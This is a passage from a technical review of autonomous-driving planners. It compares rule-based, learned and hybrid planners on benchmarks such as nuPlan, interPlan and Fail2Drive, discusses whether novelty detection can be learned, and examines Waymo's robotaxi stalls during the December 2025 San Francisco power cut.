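On Val14 with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive each had 25 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes, and Mosaic, which combines the two planners, had 16. With Mosaic's verifier and emergency stop, PDM-Closed alone had 17 and FlowDrive alone had 15. The combination had 40 without the verifier, so combining the planners did not produce the reduction.

Both planners already had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². The harder braking lets a car stop in time from a much higher speed. A car at speed v that detects a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead has a distance of 2v to stop in and needs v²/(2b), where b is its deceleration. It can therefore stop in time if v is at most 4b, which is 58 km/h at the old braking rate and 115 km/h at the new one. Le Large and colleagues did not test the wider check and the harder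 braking separately.

They inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to the benchmark, for example because a scene began just before an unavoidable crash. Four came from the constant-velocity forecast or from noise in the recorded positions. In the last two, nuPlan recorded the wrong vehicle as at fault.

The combination did improve the driving score, to 94.2, compared with 93.4 for FlowDrive and 92.4 for PDM-Closed with the same verifier. The number of scenes with a score of 0 fell to 17, from 23 and 28 respectively. A second planner also makes emergency stops rarer. At least one plan failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%.

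Still, the two planners do not fail independently. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive in 0.37%. If these failures were unrelated, both would fail in about 0.0017% of steps, but the actual rate is about 70 times higher. A scene in which one planner fails is often hard for the other, just as the members of an ensemble can all be wrong about the same input.

On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.1 without any retraining.

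| Kind of scene | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Crashed vehicles | 0 | 0 | 29.8 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 53.6 | 78.4 | 86.2 |
| Squeeze past parked vehicle | 73.8 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| Overtake parked vehicle | 9.2 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62.3 | 68.0 | 65.1 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61.2 | 41.0 | 62.0 |
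| Lane change, heavy traffic | 61.7 | 38.6 | 63.0 |

Always picking the better planner for each kind of scene would give an average of 49.6. Mosaic scores about 4.5 points more, mostly because of the accident sites, where it must have passed at least three of the ten scenes although neither planner scored anything alone. A plausible explanation is that Mosaic chooses between the planners again at each time step, so one can begin a manoeuvre that the other finishes.

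Over half of Mosaic's ten-point lead over FlowDrive comes from lane changes in medium and heavy traffic. In those scenes, it scores about the same as PDM-Closed, which earned its points in the original tests by staying in its lane. Scores in construction zones did not improve, because choosing between two plans doesn't help when both are bad.

No human score exists for comparison. A replay of the original human drives gets only 14.8, because those drivers never saw the added obstacles.

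### Handing over when every plan scores zero

Distelzweig and colleagues combine planners differently. PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its plans score zero, meaning each one causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Control then passes to a policy trained by self-play with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Fifteen zeros signal that PDM-Closed has no acceptable plan, whether or not the scene is novel.

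On interPlan, the hybrid scored 43.2, compared with 41.7 for PDM-Closed and 42.1 for the learned policy. The hybrid was meant to drive more assertively, but average progress along the route stayed at about 44%. The small gain in score came with a rise in the collision measure from 91 to 97.5, which means fewer collisions.

The hybrid did far better on Interactive1k, a set of 1,000 scenes that the same team selected from Waymo's recordings for their dense traffic, merges and blocked lanes. A drive scores 0 unless the car reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 24, the learned policy 45 and the hybrid 57.

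The hybrid checked actions in simulation only on Interactive1k, which may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. There it simulated the policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picked the best. nuPlan's simulator was too slow for this, so on interPlan the car took the policy's most likely action.

More assertive driving also leads to more collisions when other drivers do not give way. On Interactive1k, with traffic replaying its recorded movements, the hybrid caused a collision in 11.5% of scenes in the run with detailed results, compared with 3.1% for PDM-Closed and 21.2% for the learned policy. PDM-Closed caused the fewest collisions but reached the goal in only 21% of the scenes.

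### More manoeuvres instead of better judgement

The largest gains on interPlan came from giving the rule-based planner more plans to choose from. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out that PDM-Closed selects its lanes only at the first time step. If something blocks those lanes, all 15 of its plans lead to the same obstacle.

The rule-based planner, RAD, searches for lanes again at every step and adds the neighbouring ones, including lanes with oncoming traffic. It also considers typical paths taken from human driving and rewards plans that end closer to the destination. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for leaving the road or driving against traffic so the car can go around it.

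LAD, the learned half of the system, is a small language model that receives the map and the surrounding objects. It outputs a plan about 20 times a second, or about 10 times a second if it first writes a short description of what the car is doing. The combined planner adds LAD's plan and shifted copies of it to RAD's candidates, then uses the rules to score them all.

The table compares these systems with an earlier hybrid by Hallgarten and colleagues, in which a language model once a second selects a behaviour, such as merging or overtaking, and PDM-Closed computes the plan.

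| Planner | Change from PDM-Closed | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | – | 42 |
| PDM-Closed with PPO | Learned policy takes over when all plans score zero | 43 |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-7B | Language model chooses the behaviour | 53 |
| Mosaic | Second planner, shared verifier | 54 |
| RAD | Lane changes, new routes, relaxed rules | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | RAD with a learned planner's proposals | 74 |

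LAD alone scored 40, and adding it to RAD raised the score by two points. One scene is worth 1.25 points, so two scenes could account for the gain. Ghosh and colleagues still regard language as the part that helps with scenes that are hard to interpret, such as a crowded junction where it is unclear who goes first. The interPlan results do little to support that view, perhaps because the benchmark has few such scenes, but they strongly support the other conclusion, that much of what benchmarks label as hard is geometric and requires only a planner that can change lanes.

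The older language-model hybrid failed differently, often switching between overtaking and waiting, which left the car stuck. A larger Llama model scored 48 and GPT-3.5 only 40, but all three models are now several generations old.

RAD's designers knew what kinds of obstacle interPlan contains, and they tested RAD's components on interPlan scenes outside the benchmark set. RAD's 72 points therefore show that engineers can prepare a planner well for rare situations they have thought of, but not how RAD would handle situations they have not. Relaxing the rules also depends on recognising a blockage, which is easier for a parked bus than for a flooded underpass.

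### When the check is wrong

All these systems rely on a forecast, and PDM-Closed and Mosaic use the simplest one, in which everything keeps its present velocity. Its accuracy depends little on how unusual a scene looks. For example, the forecast is correct for crashed vehicles, which are rare in the training data but stand still. It becomes wrong when a pedestrian who was waiting at a kerb, a common sight, steps out.

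A pedestrian who starts walking at 1.5 m/s from two metres outside the car's path reaches it in 1.3 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h that would arrive at the same moment is 18.5 metres away when the pedestrian starts. It needs 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² and 24 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the pedestrian starts from only one metre away, the car has 9 metres, and no check based on present velocity can prevent the collision. On interPlan's pedestrian scenes, PDM-Closed scored 48 and plain IDM scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues found two scenes in which a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within PDM-Closed's two-second horizon.

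The same forecast can also make a planner too cautious. A driver who merges into heavy traffic relies on the car behind to slow down a little. At constant velocity, that car would drive into the gap, so the check rejects the merge. On Interactive1k, Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid scored lower when they simulated the learned policy's actions for more than a second. They attribute this to fixed forecasts, which ignore how other drivers respond.

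A simulated check also assumes that the car can do what the simulation predicts. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², the rule that v must be at most 4b allows only 14 km/h. The check covers only the objects it receives. On the road, a camera system might fail to recognise an overturned trailer, and the check would then pass a plan that hits it. Shu and colleagues' guard had this weakness when it compared plans with the planner's own faulty map.

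### Work zones from dashcam videos

Roadworks break another assumption, that the map shows where the car may drive. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs work zones in 17 US cities from dashcam videos and converts them into nuPlan scenes. The paper cites a June 2026 CNBC report that Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis after some drove into freeway construction zones.

In their tests, the drivable area includes only the lanes that the human driver used. The planners had not trained on the new scenes.

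| Planner | Type | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reactive traffic | Collisions, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 31.3 | 51.8% |
| PLUTO without rules | Learned | 32.7 | 40.3 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 53.7 | 2.2% |
| PLUTO with rules | Hybrid | 57.5 | 59.7 | 4.7% |

Of the learned planners, PlanTF made little progress, and Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in half the scenes. PDM-Closed rarely crashed but left the permitted lanes in 27% of scenes, probably because its internal check still treats closed lanes as drivable. When the evaluators counted every mapped lane as drivable, this rate fell to 9%, and the score of PLUTO with rules rose from 57.5 to 68.8.

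Removing the moving traffic had little effect on the scores, so the main difficulty was the layout of the work zone. Better forecasts of other vehicles would not have helped much.

Some of the low scores may come from the reconstruction, which can misplace a scene on the map by three to nine metres, a lane's width or more. Ghosh and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only scenes in which a replay of the human drive scored above 90 with every mapped lane open. A test on ordinary streets reconstructed in the same way would show how much of the drop in scores is due to roadworks.

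Training on work zones from all 17 cities improved PlanTF, but only to nearly the level Diffusion Planner reached without work-zone training, which is still far below PDM-Closed. A camera-based planner gained more in an open-loop test, where training on 3,732 work-zone scenes reduced its average distance from the human path from 1.39 to 0.81 metres.

### Traffic that behaves more like people

Part of rule-based planners' lead comes from the simulated traffic. nuPlan's IDM vehicles respond only to whatever is ahead in their own lane, so at a junction they may drive into the path of the planner's car where a person would give way. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces them. A diffusion model trained on recorded driving controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, and the others repeat their recorded movements.

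The table shows the results on Test14-Hard, a set of nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed had done badly.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Both learned planners overtook PDM-Closed. The choice of scenes puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, but both columns use the same scenes, so this choice cannot explain why the order changed. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner, though its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2.

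Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic reveals the learned planners' skill at interaction. Another explanation is that the learned traffic reduces the distribution shift. The replayed human drives gained 17 points, which suggests that the simulated vehicles now stay closer to what happened in the recordings. A planner trained on such recordings would then encounter more familiar situations.

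In the new traffic, PDM-Closed also avoided complete failure about as often as PlanTF, scoring above 0 in 81% of the hard scenes compared with PlanTF's 79%. Its average was lower because it scored lower in the scenes where it didn't fail completely. The interPlan scores of Mosaic and RAD-LAD all come from IDM-style traffic, and different traffic could change them as much as it changed PDM-Closed's.

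## Controlled changes to familiar scenes in CARLA

A scene in interPlan or CARNOVEL often differs from a planner's training data in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why the planner failed. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned planners on pairs of CARLA routes, one familiar and one with a single change. The planners' success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. The strongest planners' success rates fell most where they had to do something new, such as wait at a fully blocked road, and fell little where they only had to slow down for an unfamiliar object or ignore an irrelevant one.

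### What a high Bench2Drive score leaves open

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built Bench2Drive because researchers had mostly evaluated end-to-end planners in open-loop tests. Scores on its 220 short routes are now very high. *LEAD* (2026), for example, reports a driving score of 95 for its planner, TransFuser v6. But planners usually train on the same kinds of scenario they are tested on, with the same cones, signs and vehicles. If every blocked lane in the training data contains the same row of cones, a planner that has learned to change lanes at cones scores as well as one that has learned to steer around whatever is in its way.

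Familiarity with the town also helps. The small planner in *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator. It scored 28.6 on CARLA's official validation routes, which are in Town 13, but 13.4 when trained without data from that town. Repeats of the remaining data replaced the Town 13 data, so less variety may explain part of the drop.

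The test software can distort scores as well. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the planner's steering. The controller computes one steering angle towards a point on the plan and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its plan. In some scenarios this happened in more than half the frames. The substitution can hide drift, because the controller steers the car back to the route, and can cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

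On a ten-route subset, preventing the substitution cut the driving score of the planner UniAD from 53.4 to 19.8, while the planner VAD stayed at about 52. A baseline that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target points scored 48.6.

The software also creates its own distribution shift. In the training data, the target point is typically about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in UniAD's tests the median distance was 65 metres. With spacing closer to that in the training data, UniAD's score rose from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

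Bench2Drive's comfort score is misleading for a different reason, which is that it counts comfortable seconds, so a stuck car keeps accumulating them. Across eight planners, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues instead measured comfort per stretch of road, the correlation fell to 0.06.

Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's driving score and success rate but not its comfort score. It tests seven planners, including UniAD, whose results there may depend partly on the controller. UniAD is not among the four planners that the study examines most closely.

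### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic settings, but one is changed to include a new class of scenario. The changed routes cover 17 such classes, and the rules forbid training on them. Each planner drove every route with three random seeds.

The study combines the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into their harmonic mean:

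HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

The success rate is 0 if no drive succeeds, even if the car earned some driving score. Losses are relative to the result on familiar drives. For instance, TransFuser++ succeeded in 78.5% of familiar drives and 61.1% of changed ones, a drop of 17.4 percentage points and a relative loss of 22.2%.

| Planner | Main input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change in success | Relative change in HM |
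|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Simulator's own data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The other three learned planners, TCP, UniAD and Orion, did much worse on familiar routes. Across all seven, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. The harmonic mean fell by 16.3% and the driving score by about 9%. The driving score fell less because a car that collides can still earn partial credit.

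PlanT 2.0 was the best learned planner on familiar routes, but TransFuser++ scored higher on the changed ones, with a harmonic mean of 67.5 compared with 64.8. Newer planners score higher but lose a similar fraction of their score. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that TransFuser v6's success rate fell from 93.3% to 70.7% and BridgeDrive's from 95% to 75%.

### Losses by kind of change

The losses below are relative drops in the harmonic mean, averaged over the four planners in the table above.

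| What the changed route requires | Example | Usual familiar partner | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new behaviour | Waiting at a fully blocked road | The same road without an obstacle | 54% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | Unusual objects in the lane | A standard parked car or construction site | 34% |
| Slowing for an unfamiliar object | A deer crosses | A pedestrian crosses | 7% |
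| Ignoring an irrelevant object | A construction site beside the road | The same road without the object | 4% |

The 54% loss probably overstates the effect of novelty. On most of these routes, the familiar version has nothing in the way, so the changed version is harder as well as less familiar. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer comes closer to changing only familiarity. Steering around obstacles was already difficult in the familiar versions, and *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) also found that accident and construction scenes remain hard for most planners.

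The rule-based expert, PDMLite-F2D, lost less than 2%, which shows that a planner with full information can complete nearly all the changed routes. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules for these scenes, so its result is not evidence that rule-based planners handle unexpected scenes better than learned ones.

Relative losses are also unreliable for weak planners. UniAD's harmonic mean for steering around unfamiliar obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

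SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 were somewhat overcautious around irrelevant objects, driving about 10% slower on these routes. The small loss in score doesn't reflect this because Bench2Drive's scoring ignores penalties for low speed, as *SimLingo* (2025) explains.

### Objects that the planner detects and still hits

In the fully blocked scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably. In one example, it detected a vehicle in front but planned to continue at full speed and crashed.

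The fault in that example lies between detection and planning, so a better detector would not have helped. In the training scenarios, the car can always get past an obstacle, so the planners have no examples of waiting for a road to clear.

With other obstacles, the failure begins earlier, at detection. When unusual objects blocked only the car's lane, the four planners' harmonic means were between 11 and 23. In one case, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s laser scan, but the planner marked no object there. Many of these objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar graphic style probably doesn't explain the failures.

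A detection error doesn't always lead to a crash. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misjudged the direction of cars parked at odd angles. They reported the direction in which cars are normally parked in CARLA. TransFuser++ still sometimes drove around the cars safely.

### A picture of a road

The most extreme scenes place a large wall across the road. On four of the five routes, the wall has a picture of a road on it. The harmonic mean fell from around 100 to 0 for all four planners. SimLingo planned a path along the road shown in one picture and correctly identified a vehicle in it.

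The picture of a road on the wall cannot fully explain the failures, because a score of 0 means that the planners also failed on the fifth route, where the wall had no road on it. TransFuser++ also has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of what its surface looks like, and PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images.

However, PlanT 2.0's input is also incomplete. In the original version, it includes static objects only from construction scenes and pedestrians only while they are moving. Fail2Drive must have included some other objects, because the planner reacted to a mailbox, but it may not have included the wall.

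When a group of people walked along the lane ahead, planners often came too close and hit them when they paused. The pedestrian filter could matter here because, if it was still active, it would have removed the people from PlanT 2.0's input at that point. SimLingo, which received camera images, still collided in 87% of these drives. It slowed down, but its written explanation often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. *BLUE* found that generating such text improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes and worsened it on 23.6%.

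### Cones, signs and a mailbox

Small changes to construction sites show which objects trigger a lane change. Removing the main warning sign lowered TransFuser++'s harmonic mean from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's from 76 to 56. Removing the cones and leaving only the sign lowered PlanT 2.0's from 100 to 0. Each result comes from only a few routes, since the 17 scenario classes share 100 pairs, but the results still show that an obstacle in the lane was not enough to make the planners steer around it.

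PlanT 2.0 also reacted when it should not have. It swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centreline even though its lane was free, probably because construction cones often stand in that position. The swerve could have caused a collision with another vehicle. When the construction site was beside the road, PlanT 2.0 again swerved as if the site were in the way, whereas SimLingo slowed down and then usually drove on.

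In the 2025 study, Gerstenecker and colleagues had already found this dependence on cones by moving or removing objects in PlanT 2.0's input and recording how its plan changed. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones, it planned to drive into the sign.

They found three other learned shortcuts:

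- **Lane changes.** When the car started closer to an obstacle than usual, the planner did not turn more sharply, and its path hit the obstacle. The expert in the training data almost always changes lanes along the same curve.
- **The car's own angle.** With oncoming traffic in the next lane, the planner waited behind an obstacle. But when the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to drive on. The expert turns out only when the road is clear, so an angled car had always meant a clear road.
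- **Parked cars.** The planner learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars from which one pulls out, and it braked in advance. CARLA times this event by the approaching car's speed, so early braking delayed it. The planner was then closer to the parked car than in any training example and planned to accelerate into it.

In the last case, the planner's cautious driving led to the unfamiliar situation, much as small steering errors do when they make a car drift. The training data already included shifted and rotated starting positions, but the planner still relied on the car's angle.

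More varied training data can correct such gaps once engineers know about them. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests whether a car obeys traffic signs and reaches its destination. PlanT 2.0 did both in about 6% of drives, but fine-tuning on the missing rules raised this to 72.3%.

### Slowing down for something new

Learned behavior transferred best when the planners only had to slow down. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. Animals with long, visible legs look more like pedestrians to these planners, and HiP-AD often placed its detection box around the legs.

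SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car, instead of an emergency vehicle, took their right of way. In the training scenarios, only emergency vehicles do this.

Some of the losses come from how CARLA scores a stop. With stickers or snow on stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of drives. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalised.

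### What stopping would solve

Stopping would be enough for the fully blocked road and the wall. The planners did worst on the wall, although waiting is one of the simplest manoeuvres. The solution is easier in the simulator than on a real road, where the obstacle might stay and the car would have to turn round.

If an unfamiliar obstacle blocks only one lane, stopping prevents a crash but leaves the car stuck, so the car needs to drive around it. Beside a harmless construction site, even stopping would be a mistake. A perfect novelty detector would raise the same alarm in all of these scenes, although they require different responses.

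Gerstenecker and colleagues did not test a novelty detector, so their results do not show whether one would have raised an alarm before the crashes. The pairs would suit such a test because the familiar route in each pair could be used to check for false alarms on the same road.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in *AutoAgent0* that added an uncertainty monitor to the planner SparseDriveV2. The monitor measures how evenly the planner's scores are spread over its 32 best candidate plans and how close the top two scores are. It requests braking if uncertainty stays high for three updates in a row. With the monitor, the success rate fell from 52.5% (42 drives) to 32.5% (26 drives) on 80 changed routes, and from 75% to 60% on the familiar routes paired with them. In one scene, the warning was too brief to trigger the brakes, and the car hit a pedestrian.

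*AutoAgent0*'s own system checks each plan for faults such as collisions. If it rejects every plan, a language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, reversing and passing an obstacle. The next table shows the effect of adding the system's parts one by one, averaged over familiar and changed routes.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
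| With plan checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking plans prevented most collisions, but many drives still failed because the car had no alternative to braking. With recovery manoeuvres, the car completed more drives but had some additional collisions. The simulator paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took more than four seconds, so the results do not show that the system could respond in time on a real road.

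The full system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate by 40 percentage points on routes that required a new behaviour, but by only 18 points on routes that required steering around an unfamiliar obstacle. On many of the obstacle routes, it avoided a collision but then stayed behind the obstacle because it could not find a safe way past.

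## Is detecting novelty easier than acting safely on it?

An alarm alone almost certainly does not give the car a safe plan. No published experiment appears to have directly tested the stronger claim that detection is easier than recovery, and the usual arguments for it are weaker than they look.

### What the RIP paper claimed

Filos and colleagues made the weaker claim that detecting a shift is "insufficient for recovery" because a car has to commit to a decision, and they introduced RIP's planning rule for that reason. For example, the same alarm would call for different actions at Fail2Drive's blocked roads and at its harmless roadside construction sites.

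The paper's introduction says that a car should "at least" identify novel situations and "ideally" recover from them. This makes identification the minimum requirement, which can still be hard to meet, and the paper does not claim that identification is easier than recovery.

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues came closer to the strong claim by calling the safe response the much larger problem. Hodge and colleagues write more cautiously that identification may allow engineers to change the system, or the system to take mitigating action. *Forecasting the Past* used RIP only as a detector, and Francis and colleagues compared only its driving, so neither study shows how its detection and driving relate.

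"Easier" is also ambiguous. It could mean that detection needs less data, that current methods do it better, or that detection failures cause fewer of the remaining crashes. A detector could need little data and still be responsible for most crashes if the fallback almost never fails.

### One number against a whole plan

One argument for the strong claim is that a detector outputs a single number, while a plan in the deep imitative model consists of 40 positions, so there seems to be much less to get right in detection.

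But a yes-or-no question can still be hard to answer. Anyone who could tell whether White can force a win from any given chess position could play White's winning positions perfectly, by trying each move and keeping one that preserves the win. Similarly, if a detector could tell whether any given plan would fail in any given scene, engineers could run it on all 8,192 plans in Hydra-MDP's list and choose one that passes. This would find a safe plan whenever the list contains one, so building a perfect failure detector would solve most of the planning problem.

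A defender of the strong claim can reply that an alarm has to evaluate only the plan the car is about to follow, and that it can do so correctly with a crude rule. For example, a monitor can reject every plan that goes through deep water without finding a route around it.

This reply is fair, but the monitor must still distinguish harmful novelty from harmless novelty, or it will keep interrupting safe drives. Guérin and colleagues warn that very good results on novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the monitor that catches the most errors. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a novelty score for neural networks, also describes the practical aim as finding inputs where the model is likely to fail. The likelihood of failure depends on the planner as well as the scene. The argument from output size therefore works best for pure novelty detection,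 which is not enough for a useful alarm.

### When novelty detection can be learned at all

Even pure novelty detection has limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a 2022 paper on when an algorithm can learn the task. The algorithm receives *n* familiar examples and no novel ones, and its detector then has to sort a mixture of both. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable, for a given set of possible familiar and novel distributions, if

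average of [R(learned detector) − lowest possible R] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows

R is the risk, which in the simplest case is the share of wrong answers. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair of distributions in the set.

If the set contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable, because familiar and novel scenes can overlap. An empty straight street may look the same in the training city and in a new one. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires, for every share α of novel scenes,

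lowest risk on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest risk on familiar scenes + α · lowest risk on novel scenes

A detector that always answers "familiar" makes no errors on familiar scenes, and one that always answers "novel" makes none on novel scenes, so the right-hand side is 0. If a tenth of the scenes in each city are identical empty streets and half of all test scenes are novel, any answer for those streets is wrong half the time. The lowest possible risk on the mixture is then 5%, and the condition fails. The better answer depends on how common novel scenes are, which the algorithm cannot learn from familiar ones.

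Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different ways they can sort a set of points), any input could count as novel, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept as familiar. Neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. In one case, there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, the inputs are bounded, and each familiar distribution has a single detector that is nearly the best both on the familiar scenes and on every kind of novel scene that could occur with them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

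*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between the distributions is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Other assumptions do make it learnable.

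| Assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with one number for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel scenes do not overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar or the novel density varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
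| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no holes or dents) and has a density | Yes | No |

When familiar and novel scenes are more than τ apart, a detector can simply accept any scene within τ of a training example and raise an alarm otherwise. This never misses a novel scene, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take a very large number of examples. If each number describing a scene varies over a range of 10τ, a grid with spacing τ has 100 cells for two numbers and 10 billion for ten. Engineers would also have to know τ in advance.

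These results are less discouraging for driving than they first appear. When a new street is identical to a familiar one, the right plan is usually the same, so failing to detect the novelty does no harm. The exception is a change in the rules, such as left-hand traffic. The theorems also assume that the algorithm has no novel examples, whereas robotaxi fleets record new scenes every day. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) points to separate theory on how unlabelled data affects detection.

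The theorems cannot settle the strong claim because they do not cover recovery. *GradPCA* proves that any detector does no better than guessing on some novel distribution. But for any fixed planner, one can also construct a scene in which it fails, for instance by hiding an obstacle on the path it will choose.

### High detection scores and low success rates

Detection AUROCs and driving success rates have no common scale, because guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, while a success rate has no natural chance level. Comparing published figures often makes detection seem easier than safe action. For example, the gradient score detected coming crashes at simulated roundabouts with an AUROC of 96%, while RIP completed only 42% of its roundabout drives.

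A planner's success rate also covers a whole drive. Suppose a drive requires ten correct decisions and the planner gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete only 43% of drives. A detector that classified 92% of individual scenes correctly would score 92%, although it was no more reliable per decision.

The results for detecting novelty and for acting safely on it also mostly come from different scenes. In the Shifts data, most novelty scores did little better than chance on real traffic from new cities, so detection does not generally work well either.

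### Stopping, and San Francisco's power cut

Another argument is that no action, including stopping, is safe in every scene. Stopping is often safe, and engineers tend to treat it as safe. Le Large and colleagues, for example, exempted Mosaic's emergency stop from the check that other plans must pass. If stopping were always safe, a car would need only a reliable early alarm to avoid harm.

A power cut in San Francisco tested this on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff for confirmation and waits for the answer before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

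Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of an intersection and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

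Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on autonomously. Staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as general congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, about two per car.

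SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative as acknowledging a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders.

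A fallback that is safe for one car can fail when a whole fleet uses it. Suppose 20 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. They can keep up with 35 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has to wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars at a hearing in March 2026. Stopped cars can also block each other, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes how robotaxis in this position may have to move in a particular order to clear the road.

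The case does not clearly support the strong claim, because the delays could be blamed on either too many alarms or too few people to answer them. Waymo says that its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of situations, which suggests that the failure lay in the response. But a request for confirmation is itself a kind of alarm, and many of the requests may have been unnecessary. Part of Waymo's remedy is to mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars at dark lights in such a region need not contact remote staff at all.

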